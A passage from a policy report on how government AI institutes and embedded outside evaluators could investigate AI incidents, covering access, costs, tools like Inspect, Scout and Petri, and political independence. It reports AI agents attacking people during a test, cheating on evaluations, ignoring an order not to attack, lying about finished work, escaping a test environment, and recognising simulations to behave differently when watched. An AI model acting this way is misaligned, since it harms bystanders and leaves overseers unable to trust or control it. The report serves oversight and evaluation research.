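Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their judgments during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. OpenAI paid them no fee, but they used roughly $400,000 of free access to its models. Their dependence on that access is a bigger concern than the financial benefit, because they could not have done the experiments without it.

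The written terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR look better. Anthropic agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of its four incidents and to let its employees share confidential information. The two sides can extend the initial eight-week term, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as it needs. If the eight weeks began in September, when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in November. METR's list of updates contained no report on those incidents by 23 November, and on 5 December its front page still featured only the OpenAI investigation.

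In August, AISI said it also intended METR to review AISI's own July incident independently, though they had not yet settled the scope. By late November, METR had not listed a report on that either. AISI would be in the developer's position, with its own mistakes under examination, and METR says AISI is also one of its funders. This is a conflict of interest, but probably a manageable one if METR discloses it in the report, since AISI is one donor among many.

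### Evaluators with desks at the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. The arrangements they have since announced differ a good deal.

| Evaluator and company | Size or length | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | It can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
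| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | It pre-approves which employees they can talk to freely, and may ask for redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from early December | Six weeks | It approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and bars results about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | It agrees the access; METR sets the priorities within it |
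| Goodfire at OpenAI | Length not announced | Its own researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR's team has Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could not block publication.

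METR's first results showed the value of outside review. In August, Anthropic had judged that its models had not crossed an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing the disagreement.

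Readers could not check much of the reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and list what it could not discuss. That arrangement is reasonable for a risk assessment, but in an incident the redacted evidence might describe a training task that caused the behaviour, which other developers would need to know about to avoid the same mistake.

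Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has, and its people are too close to the company. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The November disagreement weakens the charge that METR will not contradict Anthropic, but Anthropic can still revoke its access.

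OpenAI's arrangements drew more complaints. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging system (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx also thought that only two of the four assessors could talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for disclosure periods, during which the company can ask an assessor to delay publication.

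Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, negotiated careful terms with OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes this right to explain the limits on Apollo's work as an essential part of the deal. An engineer who knows why a model misbehaved could point Apollo towards the evidence, but if OpenAI refused to release it, the public would learn only that something was missing.

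Goodfire is the least independent of the four. It specialises in examining models' activations, and OpenAI's researchers will use its findings to improve training. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire declined. Its work with OpenAI is still one of the few known cases of outsiders reading the internals of a frontier developer's models. No government institute has announced doing this. METR's planned study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is more useful for diagnosis because it includes checkpoints, training episodes and monitoring records.

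Nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, as Anthropic acknowledges. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and workspace. But according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice AISI's budget. Accenture makes money helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in the industry's reputation.

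### Whether an institute could call on them

If a commercially available model started attacking strangers and METR already had six people inside the company that made it, they could be reading transcripts that afternoon, while a government institute was still drafting its request. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to report incidents, so an institute might also hear about the problem sooner.

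The institute could not simply question the outside evaluators. They hold the company's confidential information under an agreement with it, and the announced terms provide for redacted public reports but no separate channel to a government. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An institute with voluntary access would have to ask the developer to release the evaluators from their confidentiality duties. The developer would probably agree if it wanted to cooperate, but it could refuse.

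The EU AI Office can probably obtain a private evaluator's report by using its power to demand documents from the developer. An obvious one to request is METR's longer report to OpenAI, which contains 100-odd excerpts of raw reasoning. The office also pays METR for technical help in assessing loss-of-control risks, but METR's recent agreements with developers could weigh against the Commission appointing METR staff as outside experts.

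METR may also be too busy. Its six people at Anthropic make up more than a fifth of its named technical staff. It has taken on or planned the investigation of Anthropic's incidents, the AISI review and two assessments at OpenAI. It also tentatively planned to repeat, late in 2026, its study of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), warned before the summer's incidents that such agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, in which they run without their company's permission.

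METR has estimated that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. An institute that wants outside help in an emergency would do better to arrange it beforehand, with named people, a retainer and a developer's advance consent to share evidence. AISI's funding of METR and the AI Office's contract are a start, but neither is known to reserve anyone's time for an incident.

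### Other governments' institutes

Ten members founded an international network of institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as its coordinator. Its members mostly work on how to test models.

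Government AI institutes have run joint tests to compare methods. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and found that small differences in how each ran the same test could change the score. The second covered ten languages, and models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The third, in July 2025, tested agents, including whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud and hacking. One lesson was that testers have to read an agent's transcript as well as check whether it finished the task.

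That is good preparation for a diagnosis, since two institutes that replay the same incident with different settings could reach different conclusions. But the exercises did not test the hardest part. The first two used models with publicly downloadable weights, so the members did not have to persuade a reluctant developer, protect its secrets or work against a deadline.

The network has announced no procedure for sharing evidence from an incident or lending investigators. Some bilateral agreements go a little further. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to explore exchanging staff, and Britain and Canada said that May that their partnership would allow secondments. These agreements are statements of intent and do not oblige anyone to send a specialist when another institute asks.

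Institutes can lend each other staff more easily than evidence. The unredacted transcripts of AISI's July incident contained the developers' raw reasoning, so a Canadian colleague would presumably have needed the developers' permission to read them. National policy can also hinder secondments. A British secondee at CAISSI in September 2026 would have been working for a government that was asking developers to withhold their new models from Britain.

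Test scenarios are easier to share because they don't have to contain anyone's secrets. If AISI gave its 100 simulated attacks to the institutes in Japan or Singapore, those institutes could run them on any model they had access to, including Chinese ones, and check AISI's results. Each institute would need enough computing power to do this.

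## Computing power and investigation tools

An institute in Japan or Singapore could repeat AISI's simulated attacks without owning a supercomputer. The models would run on their developers' machines, and the institute would send them text over the internet. It would need the developers' consent and a budget to pay for its usage. AISI appears to have done its whole October investigation this way.

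To run the model itself, an institute would need the weights, a cluster of specialised AI chips, and premises secure enough to protect the weights from theft. Without these, it would have to rely on the developer to read the model's activations or retrain it.

### The computers the institutes can use

AISI is the best supplied. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guaranteed it a dedicated share of the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers, and let AISI decide how to use that share. DSIT planned to increase the resource's power twentyfold by 2030. In mid-2026 AISI advertised priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, but that sum covers whole programmes, which it shares with universities and companies.

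The guarantee is valuable because demand is high. Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest machine in the resource when it launched, has 5,444 AI chips, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). Running nonstop for a year, it would supply about 48 million chip-hours. The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported that start-ups asked for more than 67 million chip-hours in three months. The roadmap also includes a commitment to use the computers quickly in emergencies, including security emergencies, so AISI could probably get extra time during a serious incident.

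A developer might still refuse to put its weights on a machine that hundreds of outsiders use. The roadmap calls for AISI's computing to be in "trusted environments", but a company whose product is its weights would want to inspect the arrangements first, and the inspection could take longer than the investigation.

The US centre is not known to have a reserved share of any national machine. The Energy Department's laboratories own some of the largest computers in the world, but the centre would have to borrow time on them or rent machines out of its $10 million. NIST opened an evaluation platform in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as providing exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. Unpublished test questions help rank models but are of little use for reconstructing an incident.

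The European Commission helps to fund EuroHPC, the partnership behind Europe's largest public supercomputers, but it has not announced a share for the AI Office. The office may not need one, because under the July regulation it can demand access to the machines on which a provider already hosts its model. Investigators would then be working on hardware that belongs to the company under investigation.

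### What cheap tests miss

Developers charge for hosted models by the token, a word or piece of a word, and testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent can use on a task. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed that these caps make models look weaker than they are. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in its narrow hacking tests only when they had at least 10 million tokens per task, and some tasks took 50 million. No model used fewer than 30 million tokens to complete The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish.

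With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance with tasks that take about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so a tester with a fixed budget falls further behind with each release. On a set of health questions, however, where a model cannot easily check its own work, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) highlighted AISI's warning that the most informative tests may be expensive.

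An investigator looking for bad behaviour has the same problem AISI had when measuring ability. The July agent attacked the maintainer only after its permitted methods had failed, so a replay that started from the beginning and stopped after an hour might have shown no bad behaviour. AISI avoided most of this computing by starting its replays just before the attack, from the agent's notes. That shortcut is sensible, but it cannot show how often a model starting afresh would reach the same point.

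*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published in December, describes tests in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network whose designers had deliberately left no way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the actual costs of these long runs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
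|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

For this kind of test, the staff who build the environment cost far more than running the model. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. All 23 successful runs together cost less than $7,000, if the average run cost about as much as the median. AISI and a security firm, SpecterOps, had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year, one person's time for five months would cost about $146,000.

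### What it costs to replicate an incident

Public estimates of these costs differ enormously, mainly because an agent re-reads its whole history at every step, and developers steeply discount re-read text. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* discusses an estimate of $12,500 for one 100-million-token attempt by Claude Mythos Preview. That estimate applies the model's list price for text it writes, $125 per million tokens, to every token, although nearly all the tokens in a long run are re-read text. Crosley also quotes AISI's own figure of about $85 for a run of that length with a model from Anthropic's Opus 4 series.

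That is $0.85 per million tokens. Mythos Preview's list prices were about five times those of recent Opus models, so if Mythos 5 cost the same as the preview, a reasonable rate for it is $4.25 per million tokens.

Järviniemi and colleagues give the number and maximum length of the runs in AISI's October investigation, but the number of tokens has to be estimated. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and results, an agent that takes T turns reads about 2,000 × T² ÷ 2 tokens in total, or 40 million for a run of 200 turns. A replay of 50 turns comes to 2.5 million, plus about half a million for re-reading the notes it started with. The model that simulates the outside world reads much the same text, at the cheaper rate.

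| Experiment | Runs | Turns (maximum) | Tokens per run | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay with edited notes, Mythos 5 only | 225 | 50 | 3 million | $3,400 |
| The same replay on ten models | 2,250 | 50 | 3 million | $16,000 |
| The 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 only | 600 | 200 | 40 million | $122,000 |
| The 100 scenarios on eight models | 3,300 | 200 | 40 million | $350,000 |

Any institute could therefore afford to replay the incident itself. Nearly all of the cost comes from testing whether other models would do the same, because those runs are four times as long and a run's cost grows with the square of its length. The two experiments on all the models would cost about $366,000. The estimate is probably of the right order of magnitude, since the outside investigators at OpenAI used $400,000 of free model access. It could easily be too low by half, because Opus 4.8's long outputs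 added more than 5,000 tokens a turn in most of its runs.

A sum of $366,000 is about 0.4% of AISI's annual budget but nearly 4% of the US centre's, excluding staff costs. A smaller institute could save money by testing only the model involved and a few of its rivals, or by running fewer scenarios.

An institute should not save money by running too few replays. When AISI added an order not to attack, Mythos 5 attacked anyway in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. About 160 runs, costing roughly $2,400 in total, would narrow that to within five percentage points either way. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that, according to its blog, continues a test where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they have settled.

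### Inspect: running the tests

Inspect is a free software framework that AISI develops with Meridian Labs. Investigators give it a set of starting situations, an agent, the tools the agent may use, and a scorer, which is a rule for judging the result. It then runs the model through each situation and logs every message, command and reply, along with the scores. The *Inspect* documentation lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

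To investigate an incident, an institute could start a test from the agent's notes with one fact changed, then score whether the agent continued its attack. The US centre also runs its evaluations in Inspect, according to NIST, so the British and American institutes can exchange tests without rewriting them.

Inspect records only what the developer's interface returns, so if the interface provides summaries of the model's reasoning, the log contains only those summaries. The scorer can also be wrong, because an agent may get the right answer by cheating. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An investigator who looked only at the scores would have counted some of that cheating as success.

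### Inspect Scout: searching the transcripts

Inspect Scout, from the same two organisations, searches logs for particular kinds of behaviour. Its basic unit is the scanner, which AISI describes as a function that turns a specific part of a transcript into a usable result. A simple scanner might look for web addresses outside the test network. Another might give the agent's commands to a language model and ask whether the agent had contacted anyone outside the exercise. Investigators get an answer for every transcript and can count and check the answers.

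Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists several sources of transcripts besides Inspect, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An institute could therefore use Scout on records from a customer whose agent had misbehaved, without asking the developer for anything.

NIST explained that the US centre had similarly used language models to look for cheating, because it had tested so many models on so many benchmarks that its staff could not read every transcript. The centre also helped shape some of Scout's features and contributed to a paper with AISI and other evaluators on how to build and check scanners.

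A scanner finds only what its users thought to look for, as Anthropic discovered when its first search missed the January incident. Scanners that rely on a language model may also be misled by the excuses in a transcript, as Anthropic's monitor was with Mythos 5. Investigators can run the scanner with and without the agent's reasoning, then read the transcripts where the results differ.

Scout can also compare a scanner's answers with hand-labelled examples. This works well for cheating, which is common. In the first days of a new kind of incident, investigators may have only one example, so they cannot measure how many others the scanner is missing. Somebody still has to read a sample of the transcripts it passed as clean. In the autumn AISI released another tool, Transect, to help people follow a long run and check their interpretation against the record.

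### Petri: simulating the surroundings

Petri lets investigators watch a model carry out a simulated attack. Anthropic researchers released it as free software in October 2025, and AISI uses its own version. Investigators supply a "seed", a written description of a situation, and choose an auditor model and a target model whose behaviour they want to study.

1. The auditor reads the seed and sets up the situation for the target.
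2. The target responds, perhaps with a command to download a file.
3. Nothing executes the command. The auditor invents the reply that a real computer would have given.
4. The two continue until they reach the limit on turns.
5. A model reads the finished transcript and classifies what the target did.

The output is a set of transcripts and classifications. When AISI replayed its July incident, the simulator based its replies on the original transcripts, which should have made the replies more accurate than invented ones.

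The method is safe, and an automated process can write 100 scenarios in much less time than the five months Zero Energy took. But the auditor has to keep a simulated internet consistent for up to 200 turns, and a capable target model can notice inconsistencies.

### When the model recognises the simulation

Some details are almost impossible to fake. A real website proves its identity with a certificate, which a computer verifies with a calculation. Petri's auditor cannot produce a genuine certificate for GitHub, so it has to report that the check succeeded. In one of AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 considered whether the "ok" it received might be made up. Mythos 5 was less consistent: in one excerpt it took a certificate as proof that it was on the real GitHub, and in another it decided that both GitHub and the certificate were fake.

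A model that recognizes a simulation may attack more freely because it thinks the victims aren't real, or hold back because it thinks it is being watched. Both can happen in one run, so investigators cannot correct for the effect just by adjusting the final figure.

More realistic simulations help to some extent. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues wrapped Petri in software that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company. None of the four models they tested could reliably tell the resulting transcripts from records of real use. But when prompted directly, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could both distinguish tests from real use. The format was probably realistic, but the situations were still a little too neat. Those models are about a year old, and their successors are better at this.

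An agent can also work out where it is when it runs on real computers. In April 2026, AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed environment on its own research platform and took steps to hide where it was. According to AISI's blog, the agent still named the institute, identified one of its operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. For the newest models, an institute has to choose between a simulation that the model may recognize and a real network that takes months to build. During an incident it would have time only for the simulation, so records of what the agent did before the investigation began become more valuable.

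### Using developers' models as tools

Because AISI used Claude Opus 5 as both auditor and classifier in October, a blind spot common to Claude models could have affected the results. For example, Opus 5 might accept the same bad arguments as Mythos 5 when classifying a transcript.

The auditor may also have affected the comparison between companies. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote far more often than any Claude model that their results were fabricated. That may be because they are more observant, or because text written by Opus 5 seems more natural to other Claude models. GPT-5.5 rarely noticed, so the auditor's style cannot be the whole explanation. AISI could settle this by rerunning some scenarios with an OpenAI model as the auditor. Repeating a tenth of the runs would cost about $35,000.

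Checking the classifier is even cheaper, because the transcripts already exist and another model needs to read each one only once. The 3,300 scenario transcripts, at about 400,000 tokens each, total 1.3 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $6,600 at a list price of $5 per million. An institute that publishes findings about one company's models should routinely run this check with a competitor's model and have people label a sample.

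Using one developer's model to investigate another's can also compromise confidentiality. AISI had Opus 5 classify the full reasoning of OpenAI's models, so text that OpenAI keeps from its competitors passed through a competitor's product. AISI presumably had terms that prevented Anthropic from reading or keeping that text. An institute without such terms might have to choose between breaking its promise to one developer and doing without the best available tool.

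Institutes can also lose access to their tools. When the US government froze Anthropic's best models in June, every user lost them, and any institute that relied on one as its auditor would have had to stop work. A developer's filters could also get in the way, since a public model may refuse to play the victim of a hacking attack or to classify a transcript full of malicious code. AISI avoids this problem because the companies switch off the filters for it.

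An institute that ran an open model on its own computers would not depend on any developer and could keep its transcripts private. Hugging Face used open models to reconstruct the July breach. But open models are less capable than the leading closed ones. AISI found that the best open models it tested in 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A weaker auditor makes more mistakes, which a stronger target is more likely to notice. An open model may already be good enough for scanning and classifying, which don't require deceiving the target. However, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are both Chinese, and a US agency would probably hesitate to build an investigation around either.

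### Models that anyone can download

When the weights of the misbehaving model are public, an institute can study it without anyone's consent and can afford the computing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it with some room to spare. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, they would cost about $97,000 for twelve weeks. For AISI, sixteen chips would be 0.3% of Isambard-AI. Doing hundreds of runs at once would take more chips, though for a shorter period.

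A downloaded copy of the model would also stay the same, whereas a developer can update or withdraw a hosted model during an investigation. The institute, or a sceptical one in another country, could therefore repeat an experiment years later.

Most importantly, investigators can work on the model's internals. They can compare its activations when it describes a victim as imaginary with those when it describes the victim as real. If they find a pattern that corresponds to recognising a test, they can suppress it, run the scenario again, and check whether the model still behaves well. This would address the question that AISI had to leave open about Anthropic's newer models. An institute could at least try this, although interpreting activations is still uncertain, as Anthropic's inconclusive results showed.

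Institutes can also retrain the model. In October 2026, AISI reported on open protein-design models whose developers had kept dangerous data out of their training. The protection worked, but it might not survive further training by others. After an incident, an institute could use the same approach to find out how much retraining it takes to remove a behaviour or bring it back.

Investigators would still lack the model's training history. If a model lies about finishing its work, they could train a copy on badly scored tasks and find that it lies more. That would show that such tasks can cause the behaviour, but not that they caused it in the original model. Confirming that would require the original tasks and checkpoints, which a British or American institute has little prospect of getting from a developer in China.

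Chinese models can also be hard to test. When AISI and the US centre jointly assessed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, they ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted, according to NIST. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the result was less certain than for other models. For the American models in the same comparison, the developers' cooperation gave the testers better access, including versions with the safeguards switched off, even though those models were closed.

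The US centre's published work on Chinese models has mostly measured their capabilities and how far they trail American models. The centre also has the access to investigate why a Chinese model misbehaves, which would be good practice for an incident because no company can interrupt the investigation.

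## Who controls what the institutes investigate and publish

The US centre can study a Chinese model with public weights without any company's permission, but since June 2026 White House officials have reportedly had a say in whether it publishes the results. An institute can therefore be independent of the developer and still depend on its own government. Britain's AISI is part of a ministry but publishes often. Its most awkward investigation of 2026 was into its own mistakes.

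### Leadership of the US centre

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, but he lasted four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that, according to the department, it settled on another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still being onboarded. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the White House stepped in to remove Burns, which some attributed partly to the White House's antipathy towards Anthropic. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

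Both versions could be true if the department changed its mind under pressure. Reuters later reported, citing The Information, that at about that time Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

Burns would have had to stay out of decisions about Anthropic, but ordinary conflict-of-interest rules can handle that. If dislike of the company was the real reason, later directors have reason to wonder how the White House would react to a finding in Anthropic's favour.

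Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach the next day. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, cited press reports that the White House had ousted both directors. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still empty in November.

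### The halt in publication

Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed details of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. The announcement is still missing from NIST's list of the centre's publications.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's June executive order, according to Gizmodo's summary. The officials were worried that advanced models could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre would continue testing models and sharing results inside government.

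The security reason is serious, since criminals can learn from a published assessment which model to try. It applies much less to an account of why an agent deceived somebody. AISI's October report on Mythos 5 explained the model's reasoning at length, and an attacker would learn little from it. The pause was supposed to last only while the government implemented the order, and the White House declared on 3 August that the resulting framework was finished.

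Rivalry between agencies probably contributed too. The order gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and some officials told the Journal that it assigned work the centre was already doing to a new group. The NSA is an intelligence agency, so it will probably publish fewer reports than a standards body would.

Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let the centre work alongside the agency and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued mainly from competition, saying that published findings help American researchers and developers and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

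Three weeks later the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which rated the Chinese model about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. It published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in late July, and one of GLM-5.3 after that model's release in August. Since then the centre has published the October incident practices and a draft on measuring how much AI helps the people who use it.

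ABC News was therefore too sweeping when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But all three model assessments since June concern Chinese models. The latest public assessment on NIST's list that is devoted to an American model appears to be a joint test with AISI from late 2024. The pause may have made less difference than it seems, because the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May and published only a handful.

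Khanna complained in August that even the centre's assessments of Chinese models had been cut back. The centre had reportedly stopped publishing on censorship and Communist Party talking points, although Trump's own AI Action Plan told it to examine Chinese models for both and to publish the results as appropriate. NIST's key findings on GLM-5.2 cover capabilities, safeguards and security, which fits the complaint. Nobody has explained the omission, which is odd for an administration keen to show that American models are better.

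Khanna also raised a report that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet in August. The centre could have investigated this kind of incident without a developer's consent, but nothing on NIST's list covers it. The centre had about 25 technical staff and no permanent director, so it may have had nobody free to investigate.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October Reuters relayed another report from The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report in which two former government officials said staff had recently been asked to report informally to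 a White House office. This is probably the same arrangement.

Supporters told the AP that it could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. It could also help the centre act faster in an incident. In June the US government froze Anthropic's best models with a single directive, and a developer would hesitate to refuse transcripts to an investigator with that backing.

Critics worry that officials could tone down the centre's findings. In June the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI. Nobody has publicly produced an example of an altered finding. Political pressure could also work against a company, since an administration that dislikes Anthropic might want a harsh report on Claude published quickly and a similar report on a friendlier company's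 model delayed.

The informality makes this harder to check. If the centre shelves a report, Congress can ask Lutnick or Raman who decided, and either could truthfully say it was someone else. In September, Cairncross's office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI. For a few weeks, one White House office had influence over both what the American institute could publish and what the British one could test.

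### AISI as its own investigator

AISI depends on its government too. Its parent ministry wants the developers' help with other projects, and Labour's plan to put the institute at arm's length from ministers has not become law.

AISI's publication record is nevertheless reassuring. It put about 40 posts on its blog between January and late October 2026, several of them unflattering to American companies. Between the reported American halt and late October, it published 18 posts and the US centre published four, which is about the same rate per technical employee. The main difference is in subject matter, since AISI named and criticised models from OpenAI and Anthropic. No minister is known to have stopped an AISI report, although a successful suppression would leave no public trace.

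The July incident tested AISI differently, because AISI had designed the exercise that went wrong. In its August report, AISI conceded that its design choices had partly enabled the agents' behaviour. It had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced", although its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people because such an instruction had not clearly been necessary for models trained to behave well.

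These are real admissions, and AISI made them within a week of finding the problem. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, called AISI's lessons good, according to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But AISI also described itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and called its settings common practice in the field. Both statements may be fair, but an outside investigator would have tested them first.

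An outsider would also have asked about the weeks before the alert. On 21 July AISI published its finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Four days later, agents with open internet access began acting against strangers. The questions would have included whether anyone at AISI considered closing the connection in between, and who had the authority to do it. Answering them would require interviewing staff and reading the approvals for the test. The October investigation concentrated on Mythos 5's reasoning.

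Anthropic had an interest in blaming the test but still found serious fault with its own model, which makes the diagnosis of Mythos 5 more credible. Anthropic's finding does not help to explain how AISI, which had an interest in blaming the model, managed its risks.

AISI responded by seeking a review from METR. The scope of that review matters more than AISI's funding of METR. A review of AISI's decisions would be the first outside account of how a government institute handled its own failure, whereas a review of the transcripts would mostly repeat work that AISI and Anthropic have already done.

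### What a missing report means

Neither AISI nor the US centre has published its working terms with developers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company may delay or cut a report. Developers do restrict the evidence, as Wijk and colleagues found at OpenAI. The American agreements that NIST announced in May also allow classified testing, and the results would normally stay secret even if the developer were willing to release them.

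A developer may also share a model whose existence is a commercial secret. If the institute finds something wrong with it, publishing anything could break its agreement with the developer. Unlike a marked redaction, an unpublished report gives readers no sign that anything was withheld.

The absence of a report on a model is stronger evidence of a fault when the institute usually publishes its clean results. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious fault and that an institute hides every bad result. If it publishes 90% of its clean results, a model with no report has about a 53% chance of being faulty. If it publishes only 12% of them, the chance is about 11%, barely above the original 10%. The US centre looks much more like the second case.

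The absence of an American report on the Hugging Face breach is therefore hard to interpret. The centre may have investigated in secret, decided that the companies' accounts were enough, or lacked the staff to investigate. In their October practices, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to share incident information publicly, but this advice is voluntary and addressed to developers, so it can hardly oblige the government to publish what it learns.

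An institute could fix much of this by publishing a register of the investigations it has opened, with the date and status of each and the reason for any secrecy. It could withhold the name of an unreleased model. Readers would at least know that an investigation existed and had not produced a report.

### The comparison with air accidents

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has more protection than any AI institute. Congress separated it completely from the Transportation Department in a 1974 law, because the board may have to criticise the department's aviation regulator. In June 2025, for example, it blamed Boeing's poor training and oversight for a panel blowing off an Alaska Airlines jet, and found that the regulator's weak supervision had contributed.

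| | NTSB | AISI | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Takes custody of wreckage and recorders, and can subpoena records | Its own test records, and whatever developers agree to share | Whatever developers agree to share, and models with public weights |
| Publication | The law requires public reports | AISI publishes often, under unpublished terms with developers | White House officials reportedly paused model reports in June 2026 |
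| Separation from government | An independent agency, outside the department that regulates aviation | Part of a ministry that also seeks the developers' help | Part of the Commerce Department, with staff reportedly answering to the White House |

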